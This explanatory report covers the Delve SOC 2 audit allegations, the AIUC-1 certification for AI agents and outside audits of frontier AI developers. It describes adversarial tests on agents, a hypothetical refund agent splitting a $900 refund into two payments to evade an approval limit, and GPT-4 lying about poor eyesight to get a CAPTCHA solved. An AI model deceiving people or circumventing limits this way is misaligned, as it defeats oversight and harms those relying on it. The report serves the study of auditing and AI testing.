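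DeepDelver therefore compared some drafts with the reports clients later received. For one client, Ziina, the only difference was reportedly the audit firm's digital signature. This is stronger evidence than the drafts alone, but a few published examples cannot establish what happened in every engagement. An auditor who tested everything and found no problems could also have left a draft unchanged, although that would not explain an insurance test with an irrelevant result.

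DeepDelver also compared the text of the Type 2 reports with the author's own company. The standard text described regular board meetings, but the company's board consisted of its founders and had never held a real meeting, so the company had submitted ready-made minutes. The text also said that the auditor had inspected confidentiality agreements for a sample of new contractors, but the company had no contractors. If this account is accurate, the auditor reported a test that it could not have carried out.

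The author admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because rewriting them would have taken too long, and that it kept quiet when Delve's software gave a potential customer false answers about the company's security. These admissions make it easier to believe that the events happened, but they also give the author a reason to blame Delve for the company's own decisions.

### The audit firms and their prices

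DeepDelver names Accorp as Delve's main auditor for SOC 2 and Gradient Certification as its main certifier for ISO/IEC 27001. The article alleges that more than 99 percent of Delve's clients had used one or the other in the previous six months, and that both firms operated from India behind American mailbox addresses, although Delve had advertised American auditors. An audit firm's location is little evidence of the quality of its work, but a customer who paid for an American auditor would want to know if the auditor was based elsewhere.

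The evidence against the other firms is weaker. One draft had the cover of a third firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number below the opinion. This suggests somebody reused a template, but Accorian might never have received the draft. DeepDelver also obtained an Accorian report on another company, which had the correct details. The article also accuses Glocert, an ISO/IEC 27001 certifier, largely because its British company had filed accounts as dormant.

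After some haggling, a director of Gradient reportedly offered DeepDelver both audits for less than $2,000, with Accorp handling SOC 2. If half of that went to the SOC 2 auditor and an examiner's time cost the firm $50 an hour, the fee would cover fewer than 20 hours for planning, testing every control, reviewing the work and writing the report, with nothing left for overheads or profit. A low price doesn't prove that an audit was bad, because software saves time and wages vary between countries, but it is a reason to ask how many hours the auditor spent.

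### Delve's answer

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or produces fake evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final opinions, and that customers may choose an auditor outside Delve's network. It also says that overlapping language is normal when many companies use the same set of controls, and that the ready-made minutes and policies are starting points that customers must review and correct.

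This response partly answers the charge of similar wording, but it does not explain why drafts for clients who had supplied no description already contained test results. Delve's own account of the process mentions customers receiving a draft report to edit before it mentions the auditors testing controls.

Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, and letters from auditors confirming their engagements. In a further statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He also called the leak a cyberattack by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and accused the anonymous author of fabricating claims and taking data out of context.

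The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". An investor may drop a company to protect its own reputation, so the removal does not show whether the allegations are true.

The table separates what Delve has acknowledged from what DeepDelver alleges. It relies on both sides' statements and the leaked files, not on findings by a court or regulator.

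| Subject | What Delve has acknowledged | What remains alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet | It was Delve's own record for tracking audits | Whether a cyberattack exposed it. In December, according to DeepDelver, Kaushik had blamed human error |
| Similar reports | Clients often use the same controls and templates, so overlap is normal | That the overlap reached the auditors' results because they had not done the work |
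| Draft reports | Customers receive a draft to edit before the final report | That Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and the auditors signed them unchanged |
| Ready-made records | Delve supplied templates for policies, risk assessments and board minutes, and has since labelled them more clearly | That Delve encouraged clients to submit records of events that never happened |
| The auditors | Delve has removed firms that did not meet its standards, without naming them | That Accorp, Gradient or any other named firm signed reports without checking evidence |
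| Automation | Delve has stopped any automation that "interacts with audit workflows" | What that automation did before |

Kaushik's changes support DeepDelver's case to some extent, because a company with no problems in its auditor network would have little reason to rebuild it. But they are not a confession of fraud, since a company losing customers' trust might make the same changes even if its auditors had worked properly. In his commentary *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver finds the allegations specific enough to take seriously but stresses that he has not verified them.

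### Why a weak report could satisfy everyone

The alleged arrangement would have saved the provider a lot of work. DeepDelver estimates that Delve's process took about four hours plus two hours per employee, or 24 hours for a company of ten. When the author's company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours. A founder who expected customers to accept either report had little reason to put in the extra time, other than to make the system secure.

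At a few hundred or a thousand dollars per report, an audit firm can make a living only by signing many of them. One difficult client can use up the time set aside for ten, and a report that looks much like the previous one is quicker to review.

Buyers could have changed these incentives by reading the reports, but many did not. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the report and only recorded that they had received one. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand the report and then move on. Like the trusting investors in the model of credit ratings, these buyers gave the provider no reason to pay for a stricter auditor.

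Other buyers asked for the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment. The author's company had neither in a usable form and lost several deals while trying to produce them. Buyers could therefore discover a problem without repeating the audit, by asking for two documents the company claimed to have.

Companies that paid for proper examinations spent more and waited longer for a report that many purchasing departments, without asking questions, treated as equivalent to a cheap one. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real controls.

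### Warnings before and after

Auditors had noticed the problem before DeepDelver's article. In the Journal of Accountancy that February, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said of some high-volume firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them identical except for the client's logo. He did not name Delve, so his remark is evidence of the general pattern but not of the specific accusations.

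The accountants in the article advised companies to find out who would perform the examination before buying it. They suggested checking the firm's size, capacity, references and peer-review results, and asking how it selects samples and protects its independence. The AICPA was considering a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge. The badge would help only if someone examined firms' work before awarding it and revoked it from those that did inadequate work.

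In May 2026 the AICPA alerted peer reviewers to the risks of high-volume SOC 2 practices, including identical reports. This measure was the most directly relevant to the alleged conduct at Delve because it concerned how peer reviewers examine auditors.

### The proposed SOC 2 criteria

In October 2026 the AICPA proposed the first full revision of the SOC 2 criteria since 2017. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the revision would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements on subjects the working group thinks need more attention. KPMG expects the new criteria to be designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3, whereas the 2017 criteria were also meant for examinations of a company's whole cybersecurity programme.

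The draft addresses AI through new points of focus, the optional considerations listed under each criterion. They cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, training data poisoning, training data management, disclosure of AI-generated output, and risks from automated decisions. If points of focus remain optional, the additions will give auditors topics to ask about but no minimum standard for the answers.

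For example, a company selling an AI agent that issues refunds might adopt a control requiring an engineer to test the agent against manipulated emails every month. A SOC 2 auditor could check whether the engineer ran each test and followed up on failures. The auditor could then give a clean opinion without determining how often a new attack would succeed, because the SOC 2 criteria set no acceptable rate. Some accountants now sell SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents.

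The AI additions will also require skills that many auditors of ordinary security controls may lack. KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the considerations for examinations involving AI. A firm that spends only a few hours on each report is unlikely to find out whether a company's defence against prompt manipulation makes sense.

In November the AICPA proposed a second revision, to the criteria for describing the provider's system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Readers use the description to work out what the auditor examined. One leaked draft, for a subsidiary of the listed company Duos Technologies, had an unusually detailed description, but according to DeepDelver its tests were the same as everyone else's. Better rules for descriptions would not have fixed that unless the auditor also had to test what the company described.

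Comments on the October draft are due by 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though firms may adopt them earlier. The changes that Umesh describes make the criteria clearer and extend them to new risks. They do not limit referrals, set a minimum number of hours or change who pays the auditor, so an auditor willing to sign a prepared report could do so just as easily under the new criteria.

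### Could peer review catch it?

Suppose a firm issues 400 SOC 2 reports a year, or 1,200 between peer reviews, and the reviewer examines only the minimum of one. If the firm was too lenient in 5 percent of them, a randomly chosen report has a 5 percent chance of being bad. But if the firm signed every report without testing anything, any report the reviewer picks will be bad. Small samples are therefore a serious weakness when a firm is occasionally too lenient, but much less of one when its conduct is of the kind DeepDelver alleges.

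The reviewer also has to recognise a bad report, which might look adequate on its own, with board minutes, a risk assessment and a completed test for every control in the file. The reviewer could ask the client whether the board had really met, or check whether a test of new contractors included any names. Comparing two such reports would be easier still, since the same mistakes and improbable results would appear in both. The May alert could make a large difference if it leads reviewers to make these checks.

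Before opening any files, a reviewer could also calculate how much examiner time a firm has for each report. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year and has five examiners, each working 1,700 hours, can spend an average of only 8.5 hours on each report. The reviewer could then ask which work the software had replaced.

Even a careful peer review may come too late, because a new firm can sign many reports in three years. Peer review also covers only accounting firms, so it cannot be used to discipline a software vendor that writes misleading templates or promises clients that they will pass. ISO/IEC 27001 certifiers answer to accreditors instead, but only if they have sought accreditation.

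Finding bad work is not enough if little happens afterwards. Oliver compares the case with BF Borgers, an American firm that audited public companies. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, but according to Oliver the firm faced minimal consequences for years, until the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work. State boards of accountancy can discipline licensed accountants, and Jeff Cook, another member of the AICPA's working group, urged people to report firms that ignore the standards. But someone has to notice the problem before reporting it, and a customer who sees only one report has nothing to compare it with.

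The alleged pattern came to light because a leak put hundreds of reports in one place. Google's public logs of web certificates had earlier exposed WoSign's backdating in a similar way. SOC 2 reports contain details that could help an attacker, so publishing them all would be a bad idea. The AICPA could instead require high-volume firms to submit their reports confidentially, and it could use software to look for identical results. This would cost little compared with repeating the audits, though a dishonest firm could learn to vary its wording.

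### What buyers accept now

Some buyers asked more questions after the allegations. When Delve announced support measures, it wrote that its customers might be hearing from their own customers and purchasing teams, and it offered them letters from auditors to pass on. Such a letter confirms that an auditor agreed to do the work, which is less useful to a buyer than evidence of what the auditor did.

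There is little sign that buyers have stopped treating the report as a condition of sale. About three months after DeepDelver's article, Scytale was still telling start-ups in its advertisements that their problem was the lack of a SOC 2 report. Nobody has published figures on how many reports buyers reject, or how often they ask about the auditor. A rise in either would be much better evidence of change than commentary from firms that sell audits or software.

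A buyer with the full report can check several things without technical expertise. DeepDelver found that every Type 2 report from Accorp listed all five SOC 2 categories in management's assertion, but the tests covered only security. A reader could have found the mismatch by comparing the assertion with the tests. The buyer can also look up the auditor's licence and ask for the auditor's latest peer-review result. For any one control, the buyer can ask the seller for the underlying record, such as the insurance policy or the last backup test.

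## AIUC-1 and the accountants' AI offering, 2025–2026

A SOC 2 report can pass all of these checks and still give a buyer no information about how an AI agent behaves. The company selling the refund agent may deserve a clean opinion on its security controls even though nobody tested how the agent responds to a fraudulent email.

Accounting firms have filled this gap in different ways. Sensiba's sales page, *AI Accuracy*, points out that SOC reports focus on IT controls and instead offers a report on agreed-upon procedures, which contains findings but no opinion. In September 2025, KPMG announced a service that includes monitoring how AI agents behave (Bramwell, 2025, *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*). According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, which summarises a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian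 counterpart, firms were already selling services that ranged from assessing an AI system's effects on people to testing whether a model met set performance criteria.

A buyer who asks three vendors for "AI assurance" could therefore receive three documents with little in common. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025), the press release for the joint report, called accountants "uniquely positioned" to provide the missing trust. The two bodies that produced the report represent accountants, who would sell the service.

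### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding (Insurance Journal, 2025). AIUC argued that companies hesitate to use AI agents because they do not know which ones to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong. It sells certificates and insurance for agents, both based on AIUC-1, a standard it publishes in full.

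AIUC-1 contains more than 50 controls in six domains. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), a guide from the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes them:

| Domain | Examples of what an assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Customer data policies, and safeguards against leaks and unauthorised training |
| Security | Attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions or to talk it out of its rules |
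| Safety | Testing for harmful outputs, and human review of those that are flagged |
| Reliability | False statements and unauthorised use of connected tools |
| Accountability | Named owners, approval processes and plans for failures |
| Society | Safeguards against use in cyberattacks or threats to national security |

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular agent that the company chooses, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how a company manages AI. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include.

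Schellman writes that AIUC-1 certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and works with the company to close them. It then attacks the agent in a series of tests. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard. If it does, AIUC issues the certificate.

### One requirement, from text to certificate

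AIUC-1 covers unauthorised tool calls under reliability. These are actions an agent takes through connected software without permission. For the refund agent, the obvious case is a payment nobody approved. The details of the following audit are invented, but it follows the steps Schellman describes.

The company submits the agent with its email and payment tools connected. In the first step, AIUC finds that the rule "a person must approve refunds above $500" exists only in the agent's written instructions, which a language model may ignore if an email is persuasive enough. In the second step, the company changes the payment software to reject any refund above $500 that lacks a manager's approval code. This is an improvement because the limit no longer depends on the model.

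AIUC then sends the agent 400 emails designed to obtain improper refunds. The agent attempts seven forbidden payments, and the payment software blocks six. The seventh succeeds because the agent splits a $900 refund into two payments of $450.

The auditor now needs evidence that the company follows its rules. The standard has sorted evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party kinds since a revision in early 2026, according to *AIUC-1*, a page on the anonymous reference site AI Era. Here the legal evidence might be the refund terms in customer contracts, the technical evidence the settings of the payment software, the operational evidence the log of managers' approvals, and the third-party evidence AIUC's test results. The auditor can check the settings to see that the approval rule is switched on, and the log to see that managers approved the large refunds.

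It is much less clear whether one success in 400 means failure. Schellman describes the last step as a "determination of conformance" and gives no maximum failure rate. If the company only has to test the agent and have working safeguards, an agent could conform whether it loses money once in 400 attempts or 20 times. A buyer would have to see the test results to tell the difference.

Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy a requirement in the safety and society domains, which involve more judgement. There may therefore be no test results to see for some requirements, and he advises buyers to ask what testing was done in those two domains in particular.

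### How much the tests can show

Schellman and AIUC announced their partnership in February 2026 and advertised "thousands of adversarial scenarios" based on real incidents. According to AI Era, UiPath, which sells office automation software, received a certificate the following month and mentioned more than 2,000 scenarios.

If 2,000 attacks of one kind all failed, a rule of thumb would put the true success rate below about 0.15 percent. But agents face many kinds of attack, and if the 2,000 attempts were spread evenly over 50 kinds, each kind would get only 40. Forty failures are compatible with a success rate as high as about 7 percent. The number of scenarios is therefore less informative than how many times AIUC repeats each one and whether the attacks adapt to the agent's answers, as a human attacker's would.

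The full audit is annual, but AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which matters for software that changes often. If a company replaces the model behind its agent at a random point in the year, it will wait an average of six and a half weeks for the next quarterly test, compared with 26 weeks for an annual one. Zeltser cautions that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so he recommends asking for the latest quarterly results as well.

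The standard also changes every quarter. The early 2026 revision altered 26 requirements, according to AI Era. CraftedTrust's *AIUC-1 Q2 2026*, a vendor's page, reports that the April revision updated or added 14 requirements and 23 controls, with more attention to verifying agents' identities, logging their actions and monitoring outside suppliers. Neither is a strong source, and buyers cannot tell from a count of changes whether the standard became harder to pass, since a revision can loosen requirements as well as tighten them. Still, AIUC-1 changes much faster than SOC 2, whose criteria went nine years before the AICPA proposed a full revision.

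Frequent revision makes certifications harder for buyers to compare. Two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version each audit used.

### Who advises on the standard, and who holds certificates

AIUC develops the standard with a consortium of corporate security leaders. The consortium had more than 60 members in February 2026 and more than 250 by the time KPMG joined later that year. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1*, written by a member who says he is proud to have joined, lists Salesforce, JP Morgan, Oracle and Databricks among the companies represented. Other contributors come from Stanford, MIT and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

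A bank's head of security has good reason to want strict requirements, because the bank will buy agents from others. Some other members work for companies that sell agents and would have to meet whatever the consortium recommends. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs contributed to the standard and holds a certificate, according to AI Era. Vendors also helped write the protection profiles of the Common Criteria. It is unclear how AIUC settles disagreements between members, or whether it has ever overruled the sellers.

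Certified companies include Intercom, for its customer-service agent Fin, the legal-AI company Harvey, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. Many announce that they are the first of their kind. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, was the first certified "AI platform in the audit and advisory category", and BlackLine calls itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn a certificate, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Customers learn from such announcements, much as they did from "SAS 70 certified", that a certificate exists, but they learn little about what the tests found.

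KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate. It covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's own staff by voice to collect their expertise, so clients can't infer anything from it about the firm's other AI tools. KPMG was fairly careful in describing the certificate's value. One of its executives told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks".

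### One company in five roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the design's most important weakness, and cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who argues that it creates conflicts of interest at every step.

Before AIUC tests companies, it also helps them fix the gaps it finds. ISO/IEC 42006 bars certifiers from giving their clients this kind of help. AIUC would find it awkward to fail an agent whose safeguards it had helped design. Schellman writes that it acts as an independent assessor and never as an adviser, which protects the final audit but not the tests that precede it.

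Accreditation is weaker for AIUC-1 than in the older schemes. ANAB and UKAS accredit certifiers for many standards that other organisations wrote, and would survive if one of those standards failed. AIUC needs audit firms to sell its own standard to their clients, so it loses sales when it turns a firm away. When Sensiba received provisional accreditation, it listed five other firms (Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind) in the market. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. BSI also sells the audit of operational controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

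The client chooses among these firms, which gives them the usual incentive to be lenient. But they cannot make the adversarial tests of the agent easier, because AIUC runs those itself. Competition between auditors can therefore weaken only the review of documents and records. This is an advantage over the Common Criteria, under which a vendor could look for a laboratory with easier tests. However, nobody routinely repeats AIUC's tests, so a mistake or a lenient habit at AIUC would affect every certificate.

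### Does insurance make the tests stricter?

AIUC's founders reply that they have more to lose than an ordinary certifier. If a certified agent causes a loss that AIUC has insured, AIUC pays. Rating agencies did not have to compensate investors every time a highly rated bond defaulted.

The argument is sound, but its strength depends on the terms of the insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC makes a profit of $40,000 a year on a certificate, and that a weakly protected agent would pay a $30,000 insurance premium and cause $100,000 in expected claims. These figures leave out the damage to AIUC's reputation if a certified agent fails.

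| Arrangement | Profit on the certificate | Premium minus expected claims | Total from passing the weak agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC insures the agent and bears every loss | $40,000 | −$70,000 | −$30,000 |
| Other insurers take 80 percent of the premium and the losses | $40,000 | −$14,000 | $26,000 |
| The company buys the certificate but no insurance | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| AIUC bears every loss but charges a premium of $110,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

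AIUC loses money by passing the agent only in the first row. If it could not tell in advance which companies would buy insurance, it would still profit from passing weak agents unless more than 57 percent of the companies with those agents bought it. AIUC would also have less reason to be strict if the policy excluded the most likely failures or capped payments at a low figure.

The last row points to a more basic problem with the founders' argument. An insurer can profit from a risky customer by charging more, as motor insurers do with young drivers, so it needs accurate tests of risk but not a high pass mark. Buyers would also benefit from accurate tests if they could see the results. A buyer who sees only the certificate benefits only if the insurer refuses to certify the worst agents.

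Insurers that do not sell certificates rely on audit results as buyers do, and they lose money when an agent they insure fails. Unlike a purchasing department that files a SOC 2 report unread, an insurer that trusted lax certificates would see higher claims, at least for common failures such as improper refunds. It could then charge more to insure agents certified under the lax scheme, which would give companies a financial reason to choose a stricter one. Claims for rare, very large losses would arrive too late to serve as a warning.

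The idea that insurance premiums discipline companies has enthusiastic supporters but little evidence behind it. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that a premium works faster than any framework document because it puts a price on failures such as data leaks, but he offers no data on insurance claims or premiums. AIUC raised $40 million in 2026, which shows that some investors expect the business to grow. It could do so either by insuring agents well or by selling many certificates.

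In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, AIUC recommended classifying AI incidents by cause, harm, time to detection and the control that limited the loss, and recording the results of reassessing the system afterwards. An insurer with years of such records could work out which of its requirements reduce losses and drop those that only produce paperwork. AIUC is still asking for common categories, which suggests that nobody can do this well yet.

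### The accountants' offering

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint product with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), a guide for accountants from The Professions Cloud, describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The partners claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The product is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to *Journal of Accountancy*, the AICPA's own magazine.

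The two parts complement each other fairly well. For the refund agent, a SOC 2 examination would cover who can change the agent's settings and whether managers approve large refunds throughout the period. AIUC-1 would add testing of the agent against attacks. Either one alone leaves a gap. For example, an agent that resists every hostile email is still unsafe if a former employee can log in and raise its refund limit.

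The combination could also improve the oversight of auditors. Accounting firms undergo peer review, whereas AIUC accredits auditors on its own authority. But unless the final rules require it, peer reviewers would not inspect AIUC's testing, the part that a buyer of an AI agent most needs to trust.

The Delve allegations raised doubts about peer review. If a firm already signs SOC 2 reports with little testing, adding AIUC-1 will not improve its SOC 2 testing. It might even make a weak report more convincing, because the buyer would see the AICPA's name alongside real adversarial tests of the agent.

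The AICPA has called the new product an "assurance certification", despite the earlier trouble over "SAS 70 certified". This is a small worry, because buyers who never understood the difference between an opinion and a certificate are unlikely to learn it from this name.

### STAR for AI and the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, runs the STAR Registry, a public list in which cloud and AI companies document their security and privacy controls. STAR for AI extends the registry to AI, using a catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. The catalogue has separate guidance for companies that build models and those that build applications on top of them.

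| | AIUC-1 | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | One or more agents that the company puts forward | The company's controls, according to its role in supplying AI |
| Attacks on the system | AIUC carries them out before certification and every quarter | Assessors include them "where applicable" |
| Full audit | Every year | At least every year, and after significant changes or new risks |

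The largest difference is in the middle row, on adversarial testing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* lets the company and its assessors decide when such testing applies. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells the auditor to look for records of adversarial testing by independent specialists. For the refund agent, the auditor might read a specialist's report from last March and check that engineers fixed the problems in it. Under AIUC-1, someone would have attacked the agent to test it within the past three months.

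The matrix is stricter about timing in one respect, because it calls for an independent assessment in response to significant changes. A company that gives its refund agent access to customers' bank details in May should not wait for the next annual audit, and a quarterly test might come nearly three months after the change. How much this matters depends on who decides whether a change is significant, which will usually be the company.

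The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* also has auditors review relevant existing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports. This avoids repeated work, but if the SOC 2 auditor tested nothing, the mistake carries over into a second scheme under another organisation's name. An auditor can guard against this by re-testing a few of the controls in the older report.

The two schemes do not really compete. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies listed in its registry could add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their entries, as they already could with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The Alliance had also contributed to AIUC-1. Buyers can easily check the registry to see whether a certificate exists, but they cannot learn test results from the mark alone.

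### Do the schemes compete on strictness or on ease?

So far, audit firms mostly seem to be trying to sell these standards alongside one another. Schellman offers audits under both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 and recommends combining them, BSI sells both, and Sensiba suggests pursuing the two in parallel. These firms earn more if buyers ask for several certificates than if one standard replaces the rest, so they have little reason to tell clients that one of the standards is too easy.

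Their marketing appeals to both kinds of customer. Schellman calls its process "streamlined" and says it takes four to eight weeks, while its announcements stress thousands of attacks. The timeline is not comparable to the four to nine months that DQS gives for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because DQS counts from a company's first inquiry and its clients have to build a whole management system.

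Buyers' demands will probably decide which appeal wins, but the evidence on those demands is poor. Contracts between companies are usually private. Schellman writes that large buyers increasingly include AI governance in their evaluations of vendors, but it sells the audits that would satisfy them. Zeltser, who doesn't sell such audits, tells companies that the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 would be that buyers ask for it, then gives reasons to get it even if they don't. Neely asks company directors whether anyone has questioned their AI vendors about insurance, which suggests that such questions aren't routine.

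If a contract requires only that "the supplier shall hold a current AIUC-1 certificate", the supplier has an incentive to get one in the easiest way. It could certify a simple agent with few tools and sell the buyer a more powerful one. A stricter clause would name the agent, its tools, the model version and the data it handles, and require the supplier to send each quarter's test results and report any change of model. Most of these items appear in Zeltser's advice to buyers. If such clauses became common, suppliers would have a reason to prefer thorough audits, because a vague certificate would no longer be enough to win the contract.

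To judge how strict AIUC-1 is, it would help to know how many agents fail the first round of attacks, how many fail a later quarterly test, and how often AIUC then suspends a certificate. Pass rates alone would not be enough, because AIUC helps companies fix their agents before testing them. If hundreds of agents went through several quarters of testing and none lost its certificate, that would suggest leniency, because companies often change the models behind their agents.

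A direct comparison would be even better. An independent laboratory could attack 50 agents certified under AIUC-1, 50 listed under STAR for AI without an AIUC-1 certificate, and 50 with neither, all of similar complexity, and publish how often the attacks succeeded. Insurers could contribute data on each group's claims over the following two years, adjusted for the amount insured. AIUC tests, certifies and insures agents, so it should already have much of the data for its part of the comparison.

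## Outside assessment of frontier AI developers, 2023–2026

Most AI agents run on a model that another company trained. AIUC can attack the refund agent every quarter without learning how its underlying model was trained, what that model can do with its safeguards removed, or whether the model's developer uses a more capable one internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

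### Short tests before release

In early 2023, OpenAI let a small non-profit group, later renamed METR, test GPT-4 before its release to see whether the model could gather money and copy itself to other computers without human help. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers concluded that the model could not yet keep itself running on its own. But they had worked with early versions and could not give the model extra training to see what else it might do.

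METR later said that it did its early work under non-disclosure agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs. It also tried to correct the belief that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if it saw something worrying.

METR took no payment from developers for these tests, though it accepted free use of their models. Taxpayers fund the government institutes that Britain and the United States set up soon afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two institutes' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. A few of the institutes' projects were also more thorough than usual, with access to a model's written reasoning or to internal documents.

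Contracts determined what testers could publish. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. Even an unpaid tester risks losing access to a developer's next model if the developer dislikes its report.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Developers sometimes mentioned outside testing without naming the testers, and contract terms were rarely public. Assessments were one-off and mostly concerned what a model could do or tended to do, with much less attention to how the company made safety decisions. Developers frequently updated their systems without asking the evaluators to test them again. OpenAI and Anthropic had assessed each other's models, so each company had an expert examiner with a commercial interest in the result.

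### Why questioning a model is not enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than "black-box" access, which only lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access lets them inspect and change the model itself, including its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Grey-box" access falls between the two. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about the training data, the code, and the developer's methods and internal test results.

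Suppose a developer states that its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor with black-box access asks 5,000 dangerous questions, and the model refuses every one. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it but have been trained to refuse. The difference matters a great deal if somebody later steals the weights or finds a wording that gets past the refusals.

An auditor with white-box access can retrain a copy of the model until it stops refusing, then ask again. If it still cannot give useful answers, the developer's claim is much better supported. The auditor can also calculate which changes to a question would make the model more likely to answer, which is more efficient than guessing. Outside-the-box access would show whether the developer had trained the model on questions like the auditor's. If so, good results would be weaker evidence.

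The argument applies mainly to favourable results, because one working recipe from a black-box test is enough to refute the developer's claim. White-box access is no guarantee either, since researchers cannot yet fully explain what happens inside a large model, and an unskilled auditor may learn little from the weights.

Developers have a serious reason to refuse to hand over model weights, since stolen weights can be used without the developer's safeguards. Auditors can instead work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers that it supplies. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tried software and secure chips meant to let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

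Evaluators can also become targets. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key giving paid access to public models in March. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but regarded both incidents as near misses. Attackers would have reason to put much more effort into an evaluator that held secrets from several developers.

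### "Frontier AI auditing"

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding form of assessment, which they call frontier AI auditing. They define it as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. A laboratory that tests a public model for a month does not meet this definition, however good its tests are. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

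The paper's case for auditing whole companies starts from what it calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. It describes four ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the developer's best-known product, while staff use a riskier internal version with broader permissions.
- The developer changes a filter or connects a new tool after the test, so the result no longer describes the system in use.
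- Each component is safe alone, but an agent that chains them together is not.
- The public service is well defended, but the computers that store the weights are not.

The higher an audit's AI Assurance Level, the more of these errors the auditor can rule out. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
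| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems with all safeguards removable, records of decisions, incidents and computing use, and interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
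| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, and continuing access to internal messages about safety | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
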